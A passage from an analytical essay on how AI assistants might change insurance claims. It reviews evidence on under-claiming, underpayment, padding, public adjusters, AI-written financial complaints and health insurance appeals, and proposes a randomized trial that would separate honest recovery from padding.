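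An assistant that writes a convincing history for a lamp that never existed lowers *k*. Suppose *k* falls from 1 to 0.25. Before insurers react, padding rises from $800 to $3,200 per claim. Insurers then cut *b* from 0.80 to 0.50, which lowers padding to $2,000, still well above the original $800.

Now take an honest homeowner with a $15,000 loss who used to leave out $1,000 of small items. She claimed $14,000 and received $12,560. With an assistant she lists everything, and her payment depends on what has happened to *k*:

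| Cost of exaggeration | *k* | *b* | Her payment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 | 0.80 | $13,360 | +$800 |
| Halved | 0.5 | 0.67 | $12,444 | −$116 |
| Cut to a quarter | 0.25 | 0.50 | $11,500 | −$1,060 |

The net effect therefore depends on *k*. She is better off as long as exaggerating costs at least a little more than half what it did before. Other values of *A* would change that threshold. People with small losses could still gain, because a lower *b* makes payments more equal across claims of different sizes.

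In the trust model, the counterpart of *k* is *v*. Dated photographs and real invoices raise it, and convincing forgeries lower it. The length of a claim could matter too. In Bond and Crocker's *Hardball and the soft touch* (1997), policyholders can make their losses more expensive to verify. The best contract discourages this by overpaying losses that are easy to monitor and underpaying claims that are hard to verify. An honest homeowner who sends forty pages of AI text without sources could make her claim look hard to verify.

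How far *k* falls depends partly on the assistant and the item. An assistant that asks where each price came from and refuses to describe vinyl as leather makes true claims easier to document without making false ones much easier. False claims are also easier to make for some items than others, since an assistant can describe an imaginary coat as easily as a real one, but an adjuster can open a wall to check for water damage. If easier drafting does lead insurers to discount claims more heavily, the models suggest that they will start with belongings and other losses for which the policyholder's word is most of the evidence.

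## Records and surveys of under-claiming and underpayment

In the models, an honest homeowner leaves a lamp out of her claim when documenting it costs her more than it pays. Real policyholders can lose money at four points. They may never file a claim, list only part of the loss, fail to collect recoverable depreciation, or accept a low offer. The invented kitchen claim, worth $5,520 after the deductible, gives an idea of the sums:

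| Shortfall | In the kitchen claim | Money lost |
|---|---|---|
| Never filing | She pays for the whole repair herself | $5,520 |
| Listing only part of the loss | She claims for the kitchen floor and drywall, but not the hallway, cabinets or drying | $4,820 |
| Not collecting recoverable depreciation | She banks the first payment and never reports the finished repair | $2,200 |
| Accepting a low offer | The insurer prices the $3,200 cabinets at $2,400, and she doesn't object | $800 |

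A low offer is underpayment, and the other three are under-claiming. They can overlap, because an adjuster who inspects a room too quickly may also leave the homeowner with an incomplete list. The quality of the evidence varies a lot between them.

### Losses that homeowners never report

Insurers have no record of losses that nobody reports, so researchers infer them from the claims that people file. Braun, Fader and colleagues did this with data from State Farm, the largest American home insurer, in *Modeling the "Pseudodeductible" in Insurance Claims Decisions* (2006). A "pseudodeductible" is their term for the smallest loss that a household would bother to claim. If a homeowner with a $1,000 deductible wouldn't claim for a $1,200 broken window but would claim for $1,500 of damage, their pseudodeductible is between $1,200 and $1,500.

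State Farm supplied deductibles and paid claims for single-family homes in six midwestern states from 1998 to 2003. The researchers kept the roughly 435,000 households that had stayed insured for all six years, then drew two samples of 3,267 homes, one to fit a model and one to check it. Nearly 60% of the households had filed no claims.

The model estimates how often each household has a loss, how large losses tend to be, and how large one must be before the household files. Together, these determine how many claims the insurer sees:

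*Claims per year = losses per year × share of losses above the pseudodeductible*

A household with few claims could have few losses or a high pseudodeductible, and the size of its claims can help distinguish the two. One household in the sample filed a single claim, for $506, so its pseudodeductible can't be high. Another filed a single claim for $34,840, which is consistent with either explanation.

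Braun and colleagues compared three versions of the model. In one, people claim for every loss above the deductible. In another, they ignore losses up to a fixed dollar amount above it, and in the last they ignore losses up to some multiple of it. The multiple fitted best in both samples. The version without a pseudodeductible predicted too many small claims and put the median loss at $1,248, against $456 in the best version. (Many losses that small fall below the deductible anyway, so the insurer would owe nothing for them.)

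On average, the pseudodeductible was about 451% of the policy deductible, but households differed enormously. These are the main types in the model, with the dollar amounts worked out for a $500 deductible:

| Share of households | Pseudodeductible as a multiple of the deductible | With a $500 deductible |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 1.00 | $500 |
| 21% | 1.27 | $635 |
| 18% | 2.01 | $1,005 |
| 4% | 2.94 | $1,470 |
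| 9% | 4.99 | $2,495 |
| 21% | 14.64 | $7,320 |

A household in the middle of this range does not claim for losses up to about twice its deductible. The average is much higher because of the last group, which by this estimate would give up as much as $6,820 on a single loss. It is hard to believe that a fifth of households would do this, and they file so rarely that the estimate for them probably depends heavily on the distribution of loss sizes the researchers assumed.

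The model also assumes that people claim exactly what they lost and that the insurer pays every eligible claim in full. But padding could produce the same shortage of small claims. If a homeowner with a $700 loss and a $500 deductible claims $1,200 to make filing worthwhile, the insurer's records contain one fewer small claim, as they would if she had not filed. The study is therefore evidence that under-claiming occurs, but it doesn't reliably measure the amount.

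### When not claiming is sensible

Some people stay silent for good reasons. Filing takes time, and it may raise the premium or lead the insurer to drop the policy. It is worth claiming only if:

*Loss − deductible > extra premiums + value of the time spent + cost of a higher risk of losing the policy*

Suppose a claim would add $150 a year to a homeowner's premium for three years and take $100 worth of her time. With a $1,000 deductible and no risk of losing the policy, she should not claim for a loss below $1,550. On the $1,200 window, she would receive $200 and give up $550, so following an assistant's advice to claim would leave her $350 worse off. But if a homeowner pays for a burst pipe herself because she wrongly believes the policy excludes it, an assistant that reads the policy could correct her mistake.

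In State Farm's records, the average second claim was $114 larger than the first, and the model fits much better if the pseudodeductible can change after each claim, usually by rising. That is what one would expect from people who fear that another claim will raise their premium or make them lose their policy, though the records don't show why anyone didn't claim for a loss.

The success of the version that uses a multiple of the deductible suggests the opposite. It implies that a household with a $1,000 deductible forgoes twice as much money as a similar household with a $500 deductible, although it gains no more by not claiming. Braun and colleagues connect this to prospect theory, an account of how people judge gains and losses, in which an extra $200 feels smaller to someone who has already lost $1,000 than to someone who has lost $100. If they are right, some under-claiming comes from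 thinking in proportions rather than calculating the effect on premiums. However, people who choose high deductibles may also have more money and less patience for paperwork, and the researchers advise caution in comparing how well the versions fit.

They also calculated that 80% of the households could have saved money with a higher deductible and a lower premium while claiming the same losses. For these households, buying a cheaper policy might be better advice than filing more claims.

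The data are more than 20 years old, and deductibles have risen since. If the median household still didn't claim for losses up to twice its deductible, a household with a $5,000 hail deductible would give up as much as $5,000 in insurance money on a damaged roof. That seems unlikely, so the multiple probably doesn't apply to today's larger deductibles.

### Belongings left off the list

After a total loss in a fire, a family has to list everything it owned from memory. There seems to be no study comparing the lists people submit with what they had, and one would be difficult to do because the fire has usually destroyed the evidence.

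California has responded by requiring people to write less of the list. Senator Ben Allen's office announced in *Insurance Commissioner Ricardo Lara and Senator Ben Allen Limit “the List”* that the governor had signed Senate Bill 495, which created the 60% payment described earlier. The law applies from January 2026 and gives families at least 100 days before the insurer can demand a detailed inventory, according to ProgramBusiness' *California Enacts New Wildfire Insurance Protections Under Senate Bill 495* (2025).

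The old rule required 30%, so the new one sounds twice as generous. But the California Department of Insurance's *Report of the Targeted Market Conduct Examination of the Claims Practices* (2026) describes the old percentage as a share of the limit on the house, up to $250,000, and not a share of the limit on its contents. For a house insured for $600,000, the two rules compare like this:

| Contents limit | Old payment without a list | New payment without a list | Left to claim with a list |
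|---|---|---|---|
| $240,000 | $180,000 | $144,000 | $96,000 |
| $300,000 | $180,000 | $180,000 | $120,000 |
| $450,000 | $180,000 | $270,000 | $180,000 |

On these terms, the new rule pays more than the old one only if the contents limit is over half the limit on the house, or if the house is expensive enough for the old $250,000 cap to apply. It also leaves a large sum that families can claim only with an inventory. A family with $450,000 of belongings could take the $270,000, decide that it can't face the inventory, and never claim the other $180,000. Nobody has published how many families stop there. Some of them might continue with software that builds an inventory from old photographs.

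The same report contains two examples of people who declined to pursue more money. It covers State Farm's handling of claims from the January 2025 Palisades and Eaton fires in Los Angeles County. In one file, the company had deducted a flat 15%, or $16,792.78, from the value of a policyholder's belongings, with no notes on the age or condition of each item. State Farm reopened the claim and contacted the policyholder in February 2026, but they weren't interested in pursuing it. Another policyholder didn't want to pursue more money for a damaged sprinkler system. The report doesn't give their reasons. They may have been exhausted or thought the deduction was about right.

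### Depreciation that nobody comes back for

There also seems to be no public figure for how much recoverable depreciation goes uncollected. Insurers could probably calculate it, because a claim file should record how much the company held back and whether it later paid. But the total could include money that insurers didn't owe. A homeowner who finished the repair but forgot to send the invoice could have collected the rest, while one who never did the repair usually hasn't met the policy's condition and isn't owed it.

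After wildfires, many homeowners could go without their full replacement cost. Neilson and Munce reported in the San Francisco Chronicle's 2025 series "Burned", as reproduced by The Pulitzer Prizes, that Santa Cruz County residents had rebuilt 144 of the 700 homes that burned in 2020. In Grizzly Flats, a mountain community that lost more than 400 houses in 2021, people had rebuilt fewer than 30. Some owners may have bought homes elsewhere, so these counts don't measure how many went without their full replacement cost.

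An insurer that depreciates too much makes the problem worse, because the homeowner must then come back to claim more of the money. California's examiners cited State Farm 21 times for depreciating parts of a building that owners don't normally replace during its life, including foundations, framing, steel rebar and wiring. State Farm disputed all 21 findings, arguing that all physical property has a limited useful life and that it had depreciated only components that normally need replacing. The department replied that the cited parts last for decades and don't lose value without some known reason, such as earlier damage. The dispute was unresolved when the department adopted the examiners' report in May 2026.

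### Low first offers for written-off cars

The clearest evidence that people accept less than their insurer owes them comes from British motor insurance. When a car is stolen or isn't worth repairing after a crash, the insurer typically owes its market value just before the loss. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates insurers' conduct in the UK, surveyed 12 firms with about 70% of the market on how they set this value.

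The FCA's *Findings of multi-firm review into insurers' valuation of vehicles* (2024) reports that firms sometimes opened with an offer below their own estimate of the car's value, or at the low end of a range. They expected to raise the offer if the customer challenged it, even without new information. If an insurer values a car at £8,000 but offers £7,400, a driver who says this is too low could receive the full £8,000, while a driver with the same car and policy who doesn't complain receives £600 less.

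The FCA considered this potentially unfair and warned that vulnerable customers were more likely to lose out. It also criticized standard deductions. Most of the firms took 20% off the value of any car that an insurer had previously written off, apparently without considering whether the old damage was structural. Some firms deducted for ordinary wear that was already reflected in the price guides' valuations.

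The FCA's review looked at procedures and averages, not individual cases. Most firms had no basic data on how often they raised a first offer, by how much or why, so the share of customers who accepted too little is unknown. The FCA found no targets or incentives that would encourage claims staff to lower valuations.

The FCA later said it expected about 270,000 motorists to receive £200 million in compensation for underpaid past claims, an average of about £740 each. Insurers had already paid £129 million of this to almost 150,000 people. MoneySavingExpert (2025) reported that the remaining £71 million was due by early 2026 and that customers didn't need to apply for it. These totals don't give a rate of underpayment without the number of claims that insurers reviewed.

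Some of the unfair payouts came from automatic deductions for damage that the insurer assumed the car already had. The FCA pointed out that these deductions were hardest on careful drivers, whose cars didn't have the damage. Honest claimants in the models lose money in much the same way, because the insurer can't tell honest claims from inflated ones and discounts them all. The models explain the low opening offers less well. Anyone can look up a car's value in a price guide, so the insurer had little reason to expect exaggeration, and it already had its own higher estimate.

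A polite letter disputing the figure could be enough for an honest driver, and an AI assistant can write one without any new facts about the car.

### California's examination of State Farm

California examiners drew 220 files from State Farm's fire claims. The California Department of Insurance's *California takes legal action against State Farm after investigation finds widespread mishandling* (2026) reports 398 violations in 114 of those files. The largest category, with 79 instances, was failing to send required status letters on time, and another 41 instances involved putting the wrong names on checks. Because violations like these are not underpayments, the share of files with violations, just over half, does not show how many customers State Farm underpaid.

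The examiners alleged 20 unreasonably low offers, and State Farm agreed with 15 of them. Several were mistakes that a careful reader might have caught. One estimate had a line for vacuuming an attic but left out the square footage, so the payment was $0. State Farm had also failed to pay for 1,100 miles of driving and for food that spoiled in a power cut. In another file, an internal document listed $2,500 of available contents cover that the company hadn't paid.

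The biggest dispute was about the extent of smoke damage. A restoration firm had estimated $159,287.50, and State Farm cut this by $128,783.32 because it considered the damage light, not heavy. State Farm said it had overpaid because its adjuster had mistakenly copied the firm's heavy-damage work into the estimate. The department's remaining objection was that State Farm hadn't explained its assessment to the policyholder, so the report doesn't settle which price was right.

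The report says $41,914.90 was recovered, or about $190 per file. California Insider's *California Insurance Regulators Say State Farm Mishandled Wildfire Claims* reports State Farm's reply that the violations required only about $40,000 in extra payments, beyond the $5.7 billion it had paid to people affected by the fires. This comparison is misleading because the $40,000 came from 220 files, while the $5.7 billion is the total for everyone State Farm had paid.

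The recovered total also excludes the largest correction in the report. An adjuster had wrongly reduced a payment for lost rent, and State Farm paid another $96,039.53 before the department asked about it. With that payment, the total is about $138,000, or $627 per file. If the sample were representative of all of State Farm's roughly 11,300 residential claims from the fires, the corrections would come to about $7 million, or a little over 0.1% of what the company paid.

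That figure is best treated as a rough minimum. The examiners took equal numbers of open, closed and smoke claims, although State Farm had far more of some than others, and one file accounts for most of the money. The total also excludes the disputed depreciation and smoke damage. More importantly, the examiners read files and didn't inspect houses, so they had little chance of finding wet insulation the adjuster missed or a coat the owner forgot to list.

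The department has also recovered more than $280 million from all insurers for survivors of the two fires by intervening directly. That is about 1.2% of the $23.7 billion that insurers had paid by March 2026. The insurers might have paid some of it later anyway, and people who never complained may have missed out on further payments.

State Farm denies any general practice of mishandling or intentionally underpaying claims, according to the Washington Examiner's *State Farm rejects California’s allegations of mishandling Los Angeles wildfire claims* (2026). The department's action against the company is the first step toward a hearing before an administrative law judge. The maximum penalty would be about $4 million if the violations were willful, the San Mateo Daily Journal's *California says State Farm violated the law in handling of insurance claims* reports.

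Los Angeles County has since sued State Farm too. La Opinión's *Condado de Los Ángeles demanda a State Farm por prácticas desleales* (2026) describes allegations that the company delayed and underpaid claims and suppressed claims for smoke damage. A State Farm spokesman said the company "strongly disagrees" with the county's account, according to Townhall's *Los Angeles County Just Sued State Farm Over 2025 Wildfire Claims* (2026).

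Surveys of survivors give much higher figures than the examination, but they measure something broader. InsuranceNewsNet quotes Joy Chen, who runs a survivors' network, as saying that 70% of insured survivors reported delays, denials and underpayment. The figure comes from the Department of Angels, a nonprofit that works with survivors of the fires. Because it combines these problems, it doesn't show how many survivors reported underpayment. Survivors also can't always tell whether they were owed more under the policy, which is one reason they might need help with the claim.

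### Claims closed without payment

People sometimes also cite the share of claims on which the insurer pays nothing. *Rating agency finds that many Texans miss out on home insurance claims* (Kimble, 2025) reports an analysis by Weiss Ratings, which rates insurers' financial strength. In 2024, insurers in Texas closed 47% of homeowners' claims without payment, up from 35% in 2016. The national figure was 42%.

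An insurer can legitimately close a claim without payment, for example when repairs cost less than the deductible or the policy doesn't cover the cause of the damage, so these percentages don't measure wrongful denial. Industry representatives told Kimble most unpaid claims fall below the deductible and some are fraudulent. Lemonade, which had one of the highest rates in Texas, said most of its claims were on renters' policies, which the data set groups with homeowners' policies. Several insurers said their figures included flood claims under a federal program, although Weiss said the data excluded them. Allstate called the analysis misleading because it ignored differences in the coverage customers choose.

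Rising deductibles alone could explain much of the trend, since they can increase the share of unpaid claims even if the insurer's adjusters are as fair as before. Many policies in coastal Texas have a separate wind deductible of 2% or 3% of the home's value. On a $300,000 house, 3% is $9,000, so a homeowner with $8,500 of roof damage correctly receives nothing. Ten years ago, with a $2,500 deductible, she would have received $6,000.

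But the total could also include wrongful denials. Consumer advocates told Kimble that a 2017 Texas law made it harder for homeowners to challenge insurers, and that unpaid claims had risen sharply since. Martin Weiss, who founded the rating agency, accepted that some claims will always be invalid but didn't believe that 40% or 50% of them could be. Settling this would require checking a sample of the unpaid files against the policy and the damage in each case.

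One of Kimble's examples suggests a different kind of shortfall. Regina Johnson claimed after a storm damaged her house in northeast Houston in May 2024, and learned that her deductible was $4,800. The article says that the insurer closed her claim because she couldn't pay it. However, a homeowner doesn't normally pay the deductible to the insurer, which subtracts it from the payment. If her damage came to less than $4,800, she was owed nothing. If it came to $7,000, the policy would have owed up to $2,200 whether or not she had the rest in savings. The article doesn't give her repair costs, so there's no way to tell which applied. Anyone who drops a claim because they don't have the deductible in cash could be leaving money behind, and this is an easy misunderstanding for an assistant to correct. (Cash can still be a real obstacle to finishing the repair and collecting the depreciation.)

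### Limits that were too low from the start

After a wildfire, many people receive everything the policy owes and still can't rebuild because they are underinsured. The limit was too low when they bought or renewed the policy, so a more thorough claim can't fix the shortfall.

In "Burned," Neilson and Munce report that Mike Kubo's family lost their house in the Santa Cruz Mountains in 2020, and that contractors charged $1.4 million to rebuild it, about half a million dollars more than the family's insurance would cover. Neilson and Munce blame software that insurers use to estimate rebuilding costs, especially a program called 360Value, which fills in details about a house from records that may be out of date. Agents rarely check those details. In a 2019 memo, Verisk, which sells 360Value, reported that the program had the foundation's shape wrong for half of the smaller houses in its test.

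Verisk told the Chronicle that the tool had since improved and that its estimates should only be advisory. Rex Frazier, who heads a California insurers' association, said it was "nonsense" that companies would deliberately underinsure their customers. A spokeswoman for another industry group said it made no sense for insurers to want smaller premiums. The reporters answered that a lower limit lets an insurer quote a lower price and attract more customers.

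Underinsurance seems to be common. Researchers studied nearly 5,000 homes damaged or destroyed by a 2021 fire near Boulder, Colorado, and found that three-quarters of the policyholders were underinsured. In surveys by the consumer group United Policyholders after disasters between 2007 and 2020, 42% to 66% of respondents said they were underinsured.

Counting this money as unclaimed would greatly exaggerate what better claims could recover. If a family owned $400,000 of belongings and had a coverage limit of $300,000, it could forget to list $100,000 of them and still receive the full limit, assuming it replaced the rest. An assistant could do more for such a family by checking the limit before the fire.

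### How much honest money is left

On claims already filed, California's regulator obtained corrections after the fires worth about 1% of what insurers paid. The true shortfall is probably larger, since a regulator mostly finds errors that leave a trace in a file or lead someone to complain. Nobody has published how many claimants receive less than they are owed, or how much less. If one claimant in ten misses a fifth of what they are owed, and losses are similar in size, the shortfall is 2% of the total owed; if half of claimants do, it is 10%. The evidence doesn't rule out either figure.

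The extra money behind that average was also unevenly spread. Most of the 220 State Farm files produced no extra payment, but one produced $96,039.53. The British motorists' average of about £740 is perhaps more typical of what someone gains by challenging an ordinary offer. A household in the middle of the State Farm sample with a $500 deductible gave up at most about $500 for each loss it didn't report, and some decisions not to report were sensible.

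A single household probably loses the most from unlisted belongings and uncollected depreciation, the two shortfalls with the least evidence. A homeowner who takes the 60% payment and stops could lose many times the value of the kitchen claim, but it is not known whether this happens to one family in a hundred or one in three. Insurers could reduce the uncertainty considerably by publishing how much depreciation they hold back and never pay, and how many families never claim beyond the 60%.

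## Claims compared with and without help

If honest policyholders often miss out on money they are owed under their policies, people who get help with a claim should receive more. The best-known figures are for public adjusters in Florida. The largest study of AI help concerns complaints about banks, lenders and other financial companies.

### Public adjusters at Citizens

Florida created Citizens Property Insurance Corporation in 2002 for owners who couldn't buy property insurance on the open market. OPPAGA examined all 76,321 claims that Citizens' policyholders filed or reopened between March 2008 and June 2009. Public adjusters represented the policyholder in 21,545 of them. In the other 54,776, the policyholder had no representative or had someone else, such as a lawyer.

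About a fifth of the claims came from the hurricanes of 2004 and 2005, so policyholders were filing or reopening them more than two years after the damage. The rest came from ordinary losses such as house fires. OPPAGA compared median payments, and the last two columns below subtract a fee:

| Type of claim | No public adjuster | Public adjuster | After a 10% fee | After a 20% fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
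| 2005 hurricanes | $2,029 | $17,187 | $15,468 | $13,750 |
| 2004 hurricanes | $18,659 | $22,266 | $20,039 | $17,813 |
| Other losses | $1,391 | $9,379 | $8,441 | $7,503 |

Florida's 10% emergency limit no longer applied to these old hurricane claims, so adjusters could charge more. For the 2004 storms, any fee above about 16% would leave the typical client with less than the typical policyholder who had no adjuster. Adjusters could later charge Citizens' customers at most 10% of whatever Citizens paid above its first offer, according to a 2013 Florida Senate analysis. If Citizens had first offered $2,029 and then paid $17,187, the maximum fee would have been $1,516.

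Claims with a public adjuster also took longer. For new claims from the 2005 hurricanes, the median was 328 days with an adjuster and 53 without. For reopened claims from the same storms, the median was 1,226 days against 1,094, counting from the original notice. Ordinary losses took 115 days against 41. New claims from 2004 took 306 days against 10, but the 306 is a mean. OPPAGA couldn't calculate a median for that group, probably because too many of the claims were still open.

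Some of the delay came from disputes. Citizens' officials said public adjusters represented the policyholder in 61% of the mediations and 89% of the appraisals requested in 2008.

### What the 747% compares

The 2005 hurricane payment of $17,187 with a public adjuster is 747% higher than the $2,029 payment without one, and public adjusters have quoted that percentage ever since. In PropertyCasualty360, their American trade association applied it to catastrophe claims in general, without mentioning that the difference for the 2004 storms was 19%. On a marketing page, Raydon asks readers to imagine getting "seven times more" for a claim.

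But the two groups of claims OPPAGA compared probably differed before any adjuster got involved. Small claims rarely pay enough to interest an adjuster, so most of them end up in the group without one. Homeowners are also much more likely to hire an adjuster when their insurer offers $2,000 for what looks to them like $20,000 of damage than when it quickly pays for a broken window.

Reopened claims make the comparison less reliable. Public adjusters handled 19% of the new hurricane claims but 57% of the reopened ones, so about three-quarters of the adjusters' hurricane claims were reopened, against a little over a third of everyone else's. If adjusters made no difference, and every new claim paid $2,000 and every reopened one $17,000, the median payment would still be $17,000 with an adjuster and $2,000 without, a difference of 750%. Real payments vary, and OPPAGA didn't publish them separately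 for new and reopened claims, so the effect of the mix is unknown but could be very large.

The 2004 figures also suggest that the mix of claims matters a lot. Hiring an adjuster is unlikely to have raised payments more than eightfold for the 2005 hurricanes but only by a fifth for the 2004 hurricanes.

One flaw, however, could have made public adjusters look less useful than they were. If the lawyers in the comparison group won larger payments for their clients, they raised that group's median.

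OPPAGA could have made a fairer comparison by matching claims of similar severity and similar first offers, since Citizens had supplied both, along with the insured value and county. Instead, it compared raw medians for hurricane claims. For other losses, it mentions separate models but doesn't describe any adjustment for severity. Even careful matching would miss some differences, because a severity code assigned at the start can't account for rot that nobody has found yet.

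Later Florida data have the same weakness. Claims Journal's *Florida OIR Report Shows Indemnity Paid Was Much Higher for Litigated Claims* (2024) covers a report from the state's insurance regulator, which counted more than 58,000 litigated property claims in 2022. People are more likely to sue over large losses and low offers, so insurers would pay more on litigated claims on average even if lawyers added nothing. No public study, from Florida or elsewhere, seems to measure how much public adjusters add to payouts on claims of equal severity.

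### Why a larger payment could be either

Even a perfect estimate of how much adjusters raise payments wouldn't separate recovery from padding. The amount that someone claims has three parts:

*Amount claimed = amount owed − owed but not claimed + claimed but not owed*

Help can raise the total by reducing the second part or by increasing the third. In this invented example, the policy owes each group an average of $10,000:

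| Group | Owed but not claimed | Claimed but not owed | Amount claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | $2,000 | $500 | $8,500 |
| Help that finds real losses | $500 | $500 | $10,000 |
| Help that adds padding | $2,000 | $2,000 | $10,000 |

An insurer's records contain only the last column and what it paid, so the two kinds of help look identical.

A single claim can be just as ambiguous. Insurance Journal (2021) describes a 2015 leak at a Miami-area house, for which Citizens paid about $7,100 because its adjuster thought the leak had damaged little more than a few floor tiles. The owners then hired a public adjuster and an engineer, who tapped on tiles throughout the house and listened for a hollow sound. The claim grew to $112,000. A hollow sound can mean that a tile is loose, but it may be loose because of the leak or because the builder laid it badly. An appeal court sided with the owners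 in that round, but the two dollar amounts don't show whether the public adjuster found a great deal of hidden damage or added floors that the water never reached.

According to The Capitolist, 75% of appraisals at Citizens since a 2021 law have ended below the initial demand, and 14% above it. Some of the reduced demands were probably padded, but others could have been honest estimates from the high end of a reasonable range, so a cut alone doesn't establish that a claim was inflated. Some of the policyholders in the 14% may have asked for too little.

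Insurers told OPPAGA that percentage fees encourage adjusters to inflate or falsify estimates. Between 2004 and 2009, Florida's insurance fraud investigators received 937 complaints about public adjusters, opened 269 cases and made 31 arrests. Arrests were rare, given that the state had 2,914 licensed public adjusters by 2009, but investigators are unlikely to hear about small inflation, such as an extra $800 for cabinets in an estimate.

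### AI-written complaints about financial companies

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, forwards consumers' complaints to companies and publishes how each company responded. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026) analyzed 1,134,512 of these complaints, dated March 2015 to March 2024, in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*.

They ran the text through a commercial AI detector, which estimates the probability that AI helped write it. They labeled a complaint "Likely-AI" at 99% or above and "Likely-Human" at 5% or below. Almost no complaints reached 99% before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which suggests few false alarms. By March 2024, 9.8% did. Another detector's results matched in 94.1% of cases. The strict 99% threshold probably misses people who used AI only to tidy a few sentences.

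After ChatGPT's release, companies gave relief, such as money or a loan modification, in 49.3% of Likely-AI complaints and 39.9% of Likely-Human ones. As with OPPAGA's medians, the 9.4-point difference may not be due to the help itself, since people who use AI may have different complaints or be more persistent.

Shin and colleagues tried to address this with instrumental variables. An instrument affects the outcome only by changing whether people use AI. They used the share of homes in a zip code that have Internet access and the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home. They also controlled for the month, state, product, type of issue, local income and education, and the meaning of the text. The estimated effect of AI was 6.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.9 to 8.9.

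The researchers tested their instruments, Internet access and language, on 624,588 complaints from before ChatGPT. If either affected relief other than through AI use, it should have been linked to relief in those complaints too, and it wasn't. They also found that people who would have been less likely to get relief without AI were more likely to use it, so they describe AI as an equalizer.

The instruments can't account for much of this precision, though. The study's estimates imply that if 5% of complaints in one area are AI-written, about 5.6% would be AI-written in an area where 40 percentage points more residents speak another language at home. Internet access has a similarly small effect. If AI writing raises a complaint's chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points, the relief rate in the second area would be only 0.04 points higher, a difference far too small to detect in a sample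 of 244,407. The narrow interval must come mostly from comparing AI-written complaints with similar human-written ones, and from the model's assumptions about who uses AI.

In another of the study's checks, the relief rate after ChatGPT appeared rose 5.7 points more in areas where people took up AI than in areas where nobody did. If AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 points for about a tenth of an area's complaints, the area's overall rate would rise by only about 0.7 points. Unless that check left out most of the human-written complaints, something else was probably changing in those areas. The main models also don't control for which company received the complaint, and some companies may give relief much more readily than others.

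The experiments are easier to interpret. Shin and colleagues took 20 real complaints and had ChatGPT edit each one to be clearer, more coherent or more professional. Participants imagined handling complaints for a company, read five complaints, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to offer money. No one saw two versions of the same complaint.

| Participants | Complaints | Increase from AI editing |
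|---|---|---|
| 301 members of the public | 20 originals, three edits of each | 0.31 |
| 303 people with finance experience | The same | 0.32 |
| 406 people with finance experience | 50 originals and 50 edits of similar length | 0.17 |

In an earlier test, complaints that had won money scored only about half a point higher than those that hadn't. Editing raised scores by more than half that much in the first two experiments, though no company's money was at stake in any of the experiments. The smaller increase in the last row suggests that length might explain part of the effect, but that experiment also used different complaints.

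### What carries over to insurance claims

The closest match is a letter disputing an insurer's offer. Someone at the insurer reads the grievance and decides whether to act on it, much as a complaint handler does. If the homeowner in the hypothetical kitchen claim disputes $800 on her cabinets, and AI raises her chance of success by 7 percentage points, the help is worth $56 on average. That is a modest sum, but the letter takes only a few minutes.

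The result is probably more relevant to claims for belongings, which depend more on the policyholder's word, than to the scope of loss, which an adjuster can inspect.

The CFPB's database doesn't record whether each complaint is true, so some of the extra relief could have gone to people the company owed nothing. The experiments don't settle this either. Two versions of a complaint with the same facts should get the same answer, so when the polished one does better, the plain one may be getting too little or the polished one too much. Shin and colleagues are mostly concerned that plain complaints get too little, and suggest that regulators check whether companies treat complaints with similar facts alike.

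The complaints also end in March 2024, when most companies had little reason to watch for AI text. Insurers that now receive many polished letters may give less weight to polish.

### Appeals against health insurers

Health insurance has more AI help for disputes, but almost no comparisons of outcomes with and without it. Claimable says that more than 80% of the appeals it generates succeed, and Counterforce Health reports a success rate of roughly 70 to 75% for its AI-generated letters. IntuitionLabs, which collected both figures, advised readers to treat them as marketing claims.

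Those rates are impressive only if similar appeals succeed less often without AI. In New York, almost 53% of appealed denials were overturned in 2025, up from 38% in 2019, according to a JAMA study covered by Healthcare Dive. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance* cites a study of Medicare Advantage, the private plans for older Americans, that found a rate of nearly 82%. Claimable's 80% is well above the New York figure but slightly below the Medicare Advantage one. An appeals provider can also raise its rate by taking only strong cases.

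AI might produce more successful appeals by persuading more people to appeal than by improving the appeals people already file. A report republished by POZ cites a finding by KFF, a health research nonprofit, that patients appeal fewer than 1% of denials and lose more than half of those appeals. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 people appeal and 45 win. An assistant that raises their success rate to 55% adds 10 wins. If it instead raises the number of people who appeal to 300, and only 35% of them succeed because their cases are weaker, it adds 60.

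*Integrating Prior Authorization Into Clinical Workflows for Care Access and Practitioner Experience*, the nearest study with a comparison group, looked at first requests for approval rather than appeals. It compared 2,403 radiation treatment requests sent through an automated platform with 4,148 earlier ones. Denials fell from 7.6% to 2.6%. The main types of treatment that doctors prescribed didn't change significantly, so the doctors probably weren't winning approval just by asking for different things. But this was a before-and-after comparison, and insurers could have changed their own practices in the meantime.

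In *Decreasing Administrative Effort Related to Non-Approval of Image-guidED Procedures*, McCarthy, Ramalingam and colleagues (2026) tested whether four language models could write usable appeal letters for a simulated patient. No insurer decided those appeals. There seems to be no published study comparing the results of real insurance appeals with and without AI.

### A trial that could separate recovery from padding

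A decisive trial would need to assign help at random and find out independently what each policy owed. Researchers could recruit homeowners as soon as they report a loss. Inspectors with no tie to the insurer would record the damage and ask the homeowners about the age and condition of what they lost. The researchers would then give one group an AI assistant and another a printed checklist, and leave a third to claim as usual. The checklist is included because a simple reminder to look in every room might help homeowners recover as much as the AI does.

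Two estimators who don't know which group a homeowner is in would price each loss under the policy. Their figures would give a range, and a claim inside it would count as honest disagreement. The researchers would then compare the groups on two amounts missing from insurers' records: money owed but not claimed, and money claimed but not owed. Payments should be a separate outcome, since an insurer may cut a padded claim or underpay an honest one.

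The early interview would help the researchers tell padding from honest mistakes. If a homeowner tells the inspector that her dishwasher broke in April and later claims that the leak ruined it, she knew the claim was false. With her consent, the researchers could also read her conversation with the assistant to see whether she or the software first suggested including the dishwasher.

People may be more honest, or remember more, after an inspector has walked through the house with them. To test for this, the researchers could inspect half of each group's homes only after the claim is in and compare the results with the other half. For belongings, researchers could film volunteers' rooms before any loss happens, but they would need many volunteers. If 5% of households claim each year, filming 20,000 homes would yield about 1,000 claims a year.

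Some people in the other groups will use a chatbot anyway. The researchers should therefore compare everyone according to the group they were assigned to, then scale up the result:

*Effect of using AI = difference between groups ÷ difference in the share using AI*

If 80% of the AI group and 30% of the usual-claim group use an assistant, and average padding is $100 higher in the AI group, the effect per user is $200. This assumes that access to the assistant changes claims only through people using it.

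A common rule of thumb for the size of such a trial is:

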